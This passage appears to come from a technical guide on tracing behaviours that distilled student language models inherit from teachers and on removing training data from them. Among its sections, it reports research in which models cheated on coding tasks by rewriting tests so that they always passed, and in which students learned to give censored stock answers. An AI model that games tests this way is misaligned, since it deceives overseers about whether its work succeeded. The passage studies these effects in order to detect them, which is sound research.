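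Suppose the firm's assistant and Company B's model both write "Wait, let me check that" in most of their algebra answers. The firm can find the phrase in the algebra solutions, so it knows that the teacher had the habit, but not when the teacher acquired it. A reward may have caused the habit, as with OpenAI's goblins. Students can also pick up some traits from reasoning that shows no sign of them, as happened with misalignment in the insecure-code experiment.

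### Comparing students of the teacher before and after

To isolate reinforcement learning, an investigator needs two versions of the teacher, saved just before and just after that stage. As in any retraining test, the prompts, sampling settings, filter and student's starting model stay the same, and several students train on each version's answers. If *f* is the rate of self-checking, the effect of the teacher's reinforcement learning is

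$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(S_{\text{after}})\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[f(S_{\text{before}})\right]$$

where *S* is a student of the version named in the subscript. The starting model needs testing too. Suppose it checks its work in 10% of answers, students of the earlier teacher in 55%, and students of the later teacher in 60%. Reinforcement learning then accounts for only 5 points, and the other 45 come from training on the earlier teacher's traces.

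The filter can distort the comparison because the teacher solves more problems after reinforcement learning, and the extra ones are probably harder and need more checking. Using only problems that both versions solve removes this difference, but it also excludes any effect that works through harder problems. If the developer alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, each round needs its own pair of checkpoints. Some datasets also mix traces from different versions of the teacher. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) reuses traces from a teacher's reinforcement learning to train students, so the same dataset can contain both early and late habits.

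Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared on-policy distillation from teachers before and after reinforcement learning. In one pair of runs, the student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of DeepSeek-R1's six released students. One teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model from the same series, and the other was that model after further reinforcement learning. A second pair of runs used Qwen3 models. In both pairs, the student improved much more when its teacher had the additional reinforcement learning. It also closed a larger share of the gap between its starting accuracy and its teacher's, so that teacher's higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the result.

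The team also ran the comparison in reverse, using JustRL-1.5B, which is the 1.5-billion-parameter student after further reinforcement learning. When JustRL-1.5B trained on scores from its earlier version, its accuracy fell almost exactly to that version's level. Training on scores from the 7-billion-parameter model had the same effect, even though that model was slightly more accurate than JustRL-1.5B.

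These experiments measured accuracy, which is weak evidence about habits. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, also measured answer length. Their teacher was JustRL-1.5B and their student was the same model before its further reinforcement learning, so that training caused every initial difference between the two. On competition mathematics problems, the teacher's answers averaged 9,300 tokens and the student's 11,190. After distillation, the student's averaged 9,720, and its accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. We can therefore trace the student's habit of writing shorter answers to the teacher's reinforcement learning.

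The student learned from the teacher to produce good solutions more often, but it could already write those solutions. Cui and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each problem from the student before and after distillation. For each problem that only the distilled student had solved, they sampled 768 more answers from the undistilled student, and they checked the solutions by hand. No problem remained that only the distilled student could solve.

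The comparison in the DeepSeek experiments isolates only the effects of the later round of reinforcement learning. The "before" version is itself a student of DeepSeek-R1, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, so any habit that DeepSeek-R1 acquired at that stage and passed on is present in both versions.

### Separating what reinforcement learning changed

A student that imitates the later teacher copies everything about it, including its weaknesses. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, transfer only the part that reinforcement learning changed. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, they compute

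$$\Delta(y\mid x)=\log\pi_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)$$

which is positive if reinforcement learning made the answer more likely. The student then trains to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

The score has a close connection to the teacher's reward. Suppose the teacher's training maximized a reward *r* minus β times its divergence from the earlier version, and reached the best possible solution. Then

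$$\Delta(y\mid x)=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

where *Z* depends only on the prompt. The score therefore ranks the answers to a prompt in the same order as the reward. With β = 0.5, an answer with a reward of 1 scores 2 points higher than an answer with a reward of 0, so training multiplied its odds relative to the other answer by *e*², or about 7.4. Real training doesn't reach this ideal solution, and the score also includes side effects that the reward did not target. For tracing habits, including the side effects is useful.

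In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter student started at 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Training it to imitate JustRL-1.5B, which scored 51.3%, lowered its score to about 50%. Training it instead on the change between JustRL-1.5B and its earlier version raised its score to 63.1%. In a separate reinforcement learning run, the checkpoint after 300 steps carried a weaker signal than those after 900 to 1,500 steps, as we would expect if the signal comes from reinforcement learning.

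The same score can show which version of the teacher a student resembles. For 64 long answers, Feng and colleagues calculated the average score of the student's most likely next tokens, weighted by the student's own probabilities. Before distillation, the total was negative for all 64 answers, so the student's preferences looked more like those of the earlier teacher. After 40 training steps on only the first 2,000 tokens of each answer, its preferences had shifted toward the later teacher across about 16,000 tokens. The score becomes unreliable where both versions of the teacher assign the text very low probability, which happens more often late in long answers.

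### Tracing individual sentences

Many developers release only the finished teacher. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, trace the sentences of a distilled student using that teacher and the student's original version:

1. Have the distilled student answer new questions, and split its answers into sentences.
2. Feed each answer to the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. Record the probability that each model gives to every token, given the text before it.
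3. Take the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each sentence. This gives one number per model even when the models divide text into different tokens:

$$p=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\right)$$

4. Compare the three numbers using two thresholds, α and β, in this order:
   - The sentence is "shared" if no two models differ by more than α.
   - Otherwise, it is a "teacher" sentence if the teacher's probability exceeds the original student's by more than β.
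   - It is a "student" sentence if the original student's probability exceeds the teacher's by more than β.
   - It is "boosted" if the teacher and the original student differ by less than β.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.15, four invented sentences would fall into these categories:

| Sentence | Original student | Teacher | Distilled student | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So 2x = 8." | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | Shared |
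| "Wait, let me check that." | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Teacher |
| "The solution is as follows." | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.75 | Student |
| "Let me try a smaller case." | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.85 | Boosted |

Liu and colleagues set the threshold α to 0.1 after ten people looked at charts of the probabilities and marked differences that seemed negligible. They chose the threshold β for each model and benchmark to separate the categories as cleanly as possible, which gave values from 0.1 to 0.2. They report the same main trends for other values of β. But they had no sentences of known origin to calibrate either threshold, so a clean separation doesn't show that the labels are right.

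The method was applied to two students of DeepSeek-R1 models and to LIMO-v2, which had several teachers, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the text, averaged over positions in the answers. For the two DeepSeek students, correct answers had a higher share of teacher sentences and a lower share of boosted sentences than incorrect answers did.

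The method can also distinguish between teachers to some extent. When the team tested another student of DeepSeek-R1 with gpt-oss-120b as a false teacher, few sentences counted as teacher sentences. But the method can't identify which stage of the teacher's training a habit came from, because the teacher's probability combines everything the teacher learned. An investigator with a checkpoint of the teacher from before reinforcement learning could add it as a fourth model. In the table, the teacher gives "Wait, let me check that" a probability 0.45 higher than the original student does. Reinforcement learning added only 0.05 of that difference if the checkpoint's probability was already 0.70, but 0.40 if it was 0.35.

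The labels can mislead in other ways:

- A "boosted" sentence can still owe its higher probability to the teacher's text, since distillation is what raised it. The rule also applies the label if distillation lowered the probability, although this is rare in text that the distilled student wrote.
- A "teacher" sentence may reflect a failure of the original student. One of the DeepSeek students started from a model that handles only about 4,000 tokens of text well. Past that point, its sentences quickly became teacher sentences, probably because the original model predicted any text poorly.
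- Averaging over a sentence can hide the decision that matters. Suppose the original student gives "Wait" a probability of 1% and the teacher gives it 50%, while both give the other 29 tokens in the sentence 99%. The averages are 0.85 and 0.97, a difference of only 0.12, which is less than the β of 0.15 in the example. To trace backtracking, an investigator should also compare the probabilities of the first word.

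To test whether teacher sentences matter, Liu and colleagues selected the trace with the most teacher sentences for each problem. A student trained on these traces averaged 58.7% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.2% for randomly chosen traces. Training on the longest traces gave 57.9%, so length could explain much of the gain.

### Backtracking and self-checking in the original student

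Liu and colleagues also sorted sentences by whether they carry out a step, check earlier work, or change approach. Student sentences already included checks and changes of approach, and boosted sentences included more of both. Almost all shared sentences carried out steps. They conclude that distillation strengthens a habit the original student already had, and cite earlier research that found the same for reinforcement learning.

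The probabilities that the original student assigns to checks in the distilled student's text are indirect evidence of how often the original student checks its own work. It may assign a high probability to a check when the preceding text leads up to one, yet rarely start one when it writes alone. A direct test is to have the original student answer the same questions and count its checks. If it already checks often, the teacher's reinforcement learning can explain only the increase in checking after distillation.

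A student may learn a habit from a trace's structure or from its content. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Dacheng Li and collaborators whose title says that the structure of reasoning demonstrations matters, not their content. If that holds for self-checking, removing traces with wrong answers would leave the habit largely intact, because wrong and right solutions can have the same structure. An investigator could test this by training one student on traces with the numbers changed and another on traces with the checking steps removed. If the first student still checks its work and the second doesn't, the habit comes from the traces' structure.

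### Cheating that appears after the student's own reinforcement learning

Khalifa and colleagues studied cheating, a habit that is easier to define than self-checking. They gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two program files, one for the solution and one with a test. A model could cheat, for example, by rewriting the test so that it always passed. They counted an answer as cheating if it passed the test without solving the original puzzle.

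The teacher was OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The team kept all 15,599 traces that passed the test, as many developers do, and 187 of them (about 1.2%) contained cheating. After training on the full set, the students almost never cheated. The team then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Several began to cheat within 100 steps, and in the final evaluation Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96.3% of its answers.

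Without distillation, the same reinforcement learning led only two of eight models to cheat, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them. The best evidence that the cheating traces mattered is a rerun in which the team removed them before distillation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate then stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. For this model, neither the cheating traces nor its own reinforcement learning was enough alone to cause the cheating.

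A test right after distillation can easily miss such a habit. If a student cheats once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 200 answers has an 82% chance of containing no cheating. But the team's reinforcement learning went through 4,000 puzzles five times, which gives at least 20,000 attempts and about 20 rewarded cheats even if the rate never rose. An investigator should therefore measure log-probabilities, as for any rare behavior, and repeat any later reinforcement learning in both arms of a before-and-after comparison.

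Some models resisted. Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated, even after distillation and reinforcement learning, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To learn whether small models had simply seen too little cheating, the team made datasets of exactly 2,000 traces and replaced honest traces with cheating ones:

| Model | Cheating rate with 5% cheating traces | With 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
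| Llama 3.2 3B | About 80% | About 80%, reached sooner |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | 45–52% |

The share of cheating traces seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B cheated far more after training on 100 cheating traces among 2,000 than after training on 187 among 15,599. But the test didn't include a run with 2,000 honest traces, which is needed to interpret the results for Qwen2.5-3B. The instruction-tuned version of that model cheated about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, so distillation on a dataset with few cheating traces may have reduced its cheating.

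The two models also cheated differently. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had trained on the traces, almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had not, changed the target number in the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the traces taught a specific way to cheat. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size, so the comparison should be repeated with one model. On ordinary programming problems, the students cheated by writing code that returned the answers to the visible tests. A model judge found cheating in 38% of the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers that passed those tests, up from 3% before any training.

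The experiment shows that the student learned to cheat from o4-mini's traces, but it can't show where o4-mini learned to cheat. Reinforcement learning is a plausible source, since it may reward a model for passing a test by cheating. Confirming this would require traces from o4-mini before its reinforcement learning.

### A habit that the released students mostly lack

DeepSeek-R1 refuses some questions about Chinese politics or answers them with a stock statement of the government's position, without writing any reasoning. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested whether DeepSeek-R1's students do the same. They gave all six students that DeepSeek released 10,030 prompts that had triggered this behavior in the teacher. The students refused or gave a stock answer to between 0.15% and 0.30% of the prompts. In most of these cases, unlike the teacher, the student wrote some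 reasoning first.

The team then tested whether distillation could pass on DeepSeek-R1's habit of giving stock answers to questions about Taiwan. They added examples of these answers to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the result. With 30 added examples, the student gave a censored answer to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%), while its scores on mathematics and science benchmarks changed little. With 10 added examples, the rate was 82%, and it rose to 98.5% when all 10 used the same refusal sentence.

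A student can therefore learn this habit from very few examples. The released students' low rates suggest that DeepSeek's roughly 800,000 training samples contained few such examples, though not necessarily none. Thirty examples would be 2.9% of the experimental dataset but only 0.004% of DeepSeek's, and the cheating experiment suggests that the share can matter. Whether there were few examples or none, the choice of prompts and the filtering probably kept the habit from passing to the students, so its absence in a student is weak evidence that the teacher lacked it.

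As the number of added examples rose, the student also became more likely to answer biology, chemistry and physics questions without writing any reasoning. It had learned the political content of the examples and, separately, their structure, which it applied to subjects the examples never mentioned. An investigator who found a student skipping its reasoning on chemistry questions might not think to look for political answers in its training data.

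It is unclear which training stage taught DeepSeek-R1 to censor its answers. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to its training, censored 13.4% of the same prompts. The difference can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because the two models' other training also differs. The gap is also exaggerated, because the team chose prompts that triggered censorship in DeepSeek-R1.

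### Habits that come from the teacher's scores

With on-policy distillation, a student can acquire a habit from how the teacher scores text, even if the teacher doesn't write that way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the general effect in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, using a copy of the student at a different temperature as the teacher. They adjusted that temperature to keep the student's uncertainty about its next token near a chosen level. The student followed these changes under on-policy distillation, but not under ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward did not depend on uncertainty.

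Another experiment compared two versions of a Qwen3-8B teacher that differed in one part of their reinforcement learning. The second had also trained with a penalty for long answers, and its answers averaged 4,356 tokens, compared with 5,036 for the first. The two teachers had almost the same accuracy, 58.98% and 58.92%, but a Qwen3-4B student of the first reached 58.96%, while a student of the second reached 56.88%.

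This design can link a habit to a particular reward, which is more precise than comparing a teacher before and after the whole reinforcement learning stage. However, the method differed from plain on-policy distillation because the student had its own reward for correct answers, and the teacher's probabilities only adjusted how much credit each token in those answers received. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second teacher favored reasoning too short for a small student to follow. They report the two students' accuracy but not the length of their answers, so we can't tell whether the second teacher's student wrote less.

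Cui and colleagues describe a student with a habit that its teacher almost never showed. They used Qwen3-4B to score answers written by Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| | Answers cut off at the length limit | Answers with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before distillation | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after distillation | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The teacher here was a general-purpose model, so the kind of reinforcement learning that produced JustRL-1.5B can't explain this collapse. A likely cause is the scoring rule, which compares the teacher's probability for each token with the student's. Once a passage has repeated several times, both models can predict the next token almost perfectly. If the teacher gives it 98% and the student 97%, the score is about 0.01. In ordinary text, the student may give a token 50% where the teacher gives it 20%, for a score of −0.92, so repetition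 scores higher.

Teachers trained with reinforcement learning can also cause problems. When Li and colleagues used JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, limits of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens per answer worked best, while limits of 10,000 or 15,000 made training unstable late in the run. They also had the teacher finish answers that the student had started. This improved accuracy by 37 points when the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 points after 16,000, so the teacher seems to give poor guidance on text that differs greatly from its own.

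Excluding from the loss any answers that reached the length limit reduced the collapse that Cui and colleagues observed, and raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 10.2% to 13.2% with the same teacher. Starting from a student already fine-tuned on the teacher's answers prevented the collapse and gave an average accuracy of 16.4%.

The problem was visible before training. Cui and colleagues had each teacher score answers from its untrained student, then sorted the answers into ten groups. JustRL-1.5B gave its highest scores to answers that were shorter and more often correct, while Qwen3-4B gave its highest scores to long, repetitive answers that were almost never correct. An investigator who still has the student's starting model can run the same check to see whether the teacher gave high scores to a habit, even one that doesn't appear in the teacher's own writing.

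## Removing teacher training data and its effect on the student

Suppose Company B deletes its introductory dialogues and retrains its model without them. The firm's assistant, which was distilled from the old model, will still answer "Company B", because retraining a teacher doesn't change the parameters of a student that has already been trained. Retraining the assistant on the stored algebra solutions wouldn't help either, since the old model wrote them.

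Exact removal produces a student from the same distribution as students trained without the data. This normally requires the same full rerun as a retraining test, with newly generated data and a new student that starts from weights the deleted documents never affected. Approximate methods instead adjust the finished model, for example with a correction based on influence functions, but for deep networks they generally can't guarantee that the data's influence is gone.

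### Limiting how far a deletion spreads

*Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation* (Quan, Li and Montana, 2025) presents PURGE, a method that reduces the computation needed for exact removal. PURGE builds on SISA, an earlier method for single models. SISA splits the training data into shards, trains one model on each, and averages the models' outputs. The developer trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and saves a checkpoint after each slice. To delete a document, the developer returns the model for that document's shard to the checkpoint before the slice containing it and retrains from there.

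Ordinary distillation undoes this separation. If every part of the student learns from the teacher's averaged output, a change in one teacher part changes every label, and the developer has to retrain the whole student. PURGE keeps the parts separate:

1. Train each teacher part on its own shard, and assign it to exactly one student part.
2. Divide each student part's data into as many chunks as it has teachers.
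3. Have the first teacher label the first chunk, the first two teachers together label the second, and so on.
4. Train the student part on the first chunk, then on the first and second together, and so on. Save a checkpoint after each stage.
5. When a document leaves a teacher's data, retrain that teacher and recompute the labels it contributed to. Return its student part to the checkpoint before the first of those labels, and continue training.

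Suppose there are four teachers, two student parts and 40,000 student examples. Teachers A and B belong to the first student part, and C and D to the second. Each student part has two chunks of 10,000 examples, so its two stages process 10,000 and 20,000 examples, or 30,000 in all. Training both parts processes 60,000.

| Document removed from | Labels to recompute | Checkpoint to return to | Examples to process again |
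|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 20,000 | First student part, before training | 30,000 |
| Teacher B | 10,000 | First student part, after its first chunk | 20,000 |
| Teacher C | 20,000 | Second student part, before training | 30,000 |
| Teacher D | 10,000 | Second student part, after its first chunk | 20,000 |
| Any teacher, with ordinary distillation | 40,000 | Both student parts, before training | 60,000 |

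If each teacher is equally likely to lose a document, PURGE processes 25,000 examples on average, which makes retraining the student 2.4 times faster. For *N* student parts with *c* teachers each and *r* slices per chunk, Quan and colleagues derive a speed-up of

$$N\cdot\frac{6c^2r+6c}{4c^2r+3cr+3c-r+3}$$

which gives 2.4 for *N* = 2, *c* = 2 and *r* = 1. Four student parts with one teacher each would raise it to 4, but each part would then train on only 10,000 examples.

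The team tested the method on image classifiers with 32 teacher parts. After 100 deletion requests on MNIST, retraining was up to about 32 times faster with 32 student parts than with ordinary distillation. These timings exclude retraining the teacher and recomputing labels, so the whole pipeline would save less. Accuracy was about the same as for a sharded student that learned from the whole teacher, at 97.16% against 97.08% on MNIST and 83.09% against 83.44% on SVHN, a set of house-number images.

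Sharding itself can reduce accuracy far more. On CIFAR-100, both kinds of student reached about 26% to 27%, and the teacher reached only 30.5%. Each of the teacher's 32 parts had trained on fewer than 2,000 images from 100 classes. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained a single model on all of CIFAR-100 with hard labels, and it reached 74.4%.

PURGE uses a growing set of teachers for stability. If a different single teacher labeled each chunk, the same rollback would be needed, but the student's targets would change abruptly between chunks. With one student part learning from all 32 teachers, the single-teacher version lost 7.35% accuracy on SVHN relative to ordinary distillation, while PURGE lost 0.18%.

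PURGE is better suited to a few isolated deletions than to removing a whole source. Ten documents scattered at random over 32 teacher parts would affect about nine of them, while thousands of introductory dialogues would affect all 32. A developer who expects to remove a source should therefore put all of it in one shard before training. The student also has to run all its parts to answer a question, which uses up some of the computation that distillation is meant to save. And if the parts start from a pretrained model that has already trained on the document, rolling them back to their starting point doesn't remove its influence.

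### Matching outputs with different weights

A developer who can't rerun the whole pipeline may settle for the weaker goal of a student that lacks an unwanted capability and can't easily regain it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied whether a student's outputs can show that it meets this goal.

In one experiment, researchers pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean. They also trained an "oracle", a model of the same design, on only the English half. Then they trained two students to match the oracle's full token probabilities on both English and Korean text. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. By the end, both gave almost the same probabilities as the oracle, so neither appeared to be proficient in Korean.

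The team told them apart with a relearning test, which fine-tunes a model on the kind of material it is supposed to have lost and measures how fast the ability returns. They trained each model on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, at ten different learning rates. At each checkpoint they kept the best result from any learning rate, as a determined attacker would:

$$R_k(M)=\min_{\eta}\,L_{\text{Korean}}\left(M\text{ after }k\text{ steps at learning rate }\eta\right)$$

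If a model's loss falls much faster than that of an oracle, which never trained on the removed material, the model has kept something that helps it relearn. The comparison is necessary because a model can also learn the material for the first time during the test. In a second experiment, on arithmetic, an oracle that had never trained on multiplication or division still reached 50%.

The student with random starting weights relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The student that started from the bilingual model relearned it much faster, although the two students had been nearly indistinguishable before the test. Training the second student to match the oracle's outputs had hidden its Korean without removing the underlying ability.

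Training an oracle requires a filtered dataset, which developers often don't have. The team therefore used existing unlearning methods to suppress the unwanted capability in the original model, then distilled that model into a student with random initial weights. One method trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on Korean text. This raised the model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Without distillation, the unlearned models quickly relearned the suppressed capability, but their students relearned it much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

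The student's resistance to relearning depends on how well unlearning suppresses the capability in the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the least successful method left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3% for the best method, and the resulting student resisted relearning less. In a discussion of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* on the forum LessWrong, the team also describes a teacher that had unlearned how to tell stories involving trees, but whose student was still vulnerable to relearning.

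Removing sensitive text from the distillation data without changing the teacher can also fail, because the teacher's soft labels on the remaining text may still reveal what was removed. In a preliminary experiment with children's stories, this filtering didn't stop the student from acquiring the capability. It did work for Korean, which appears in very different contexts from English.

### Adding noise to part of the weights

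Distilling into random weights costs about as much as pretraining did in these experiments. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The student starts from

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta\,\varepsilon$$

where ε is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the original weights to replace. The student then trains on the suppressed model's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the material to be kept, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

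At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, since the distillation uses unlabeled text. Adding less noise reduces the compute further but also weakens the resistance to relearning. In the LessWrong discussion, a member of the team estimates that half the protection takes about 30% of the compute needed for retraining.

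The method worked less well on Gemma 2 2B, a released model from which the team tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. The model relearned this knowledge more slowly, but its average score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The team thinks the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

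### How this compares with subliminal learning

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later essay by the lead author, connects these results with subliminal learning. A student with fresh weights learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't learn what those outputs don't express. A student with shared weights can keep a capability it already had, as the bilingual model did. It can also recover one that the outputs express only weakly, as when a student in *Beyond Owls* partly learned a random network's function from soft labels on unrelated text.

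Newer results show that traits can pass between models with different starting weights, contrary to the essay's claim. Tang and colleagues compared small Pythia models that differed in both their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data. In these pairs, 19% of students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did, far more than chance would produce, though the median gain among them was only 0.8 percentage points. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student and a Qwen student on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while the Qwen student did so in 57% to 80%. However, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction for three animals.

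These students weren't fresh in Lee and colleagues' sense, because pretraining had already taught them what a cat is. A slight influence may be enough to change a preference between known animals but not to teach a language. The small networks of Behrens and Zdeborová are a closer comparison, because they had no pretraining and still recovered a teacher's memorized answers from soft labels.

Subliminal learning experiments also tend to test a student right after distillation, whereas the Korean result appears only after further training on Korean. The oracle had never learned Korean, and the suppressed teachers were trained specifically to hide it, but a teacher with a preference for owls is not trained to hide it.

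None of these experiments tests the case where a teacher learns a capability, a developer suppresses it, and a student starts from the base model the teacher had before learning it. The student's weights don't yet contain the capability, but they are close enough to the teacher's that faint traces in the teacher's outputs might restore it. An investigator therefore shouldn't assume that suppressing a capability in a teacher protects students that share its base model.

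### Certifying that the data is gone

Someone asked to certify removal should first settle which claim to certify. "These documents no longer influence the student" requires a rerun. "The student can't easily recover this behavior" can rest on tests. A check for either claim could go as follows:

1. List every place where the documents or copies of them entered: the teacher's data, the student's base model, the prompts and the filter.
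2. For exact removal, rerun everything downstream of the earliest such place, starting from checkpoints that predate the documents. Confirm from training records that each new stage used the new version of the one before. If the records are missing, no test of the finished student can replace them.
3. Obtain a reference student from a pipeline that never contained the documents, ideally with several seeds. A smaller pipeline is cheaper but gives weaker evidence.
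4. Compare the log-probability of the behavior in the two students, using varied prompts and system prompts.
5. Run the relearning test on both, with several learning rates. The difference between them should be no larger than the difference between reference students with different seeds.
6. Measure the abilities that the student should have kept, and how fast it learns an unrelated task. A badly damaged model may relearn slowly simply because it learns everything slowly.

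Measuring the distance between the old and new weights can't replace the relearning test. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a random or destructive update can move a model far from its original weights, and so seem robust, without removing the unwanted knowledge in any useful sense.

A clean behavioral test shows even less. If the firm's assistant never answers "Company B" in 1,000 independent trials, the true rate on those prompts is probably below 0.3%. But the assistant might still give that answer under another system prompt, and its weights might still encode the habit. The bilingual student would have passed such a test for Korean. So if Company B supplies new algebra solutions from a retrained model, the firm should check the original open model for the same habit and then train a new assistant from it. Continuing to train the old assistant could hide the habit without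 removing it.
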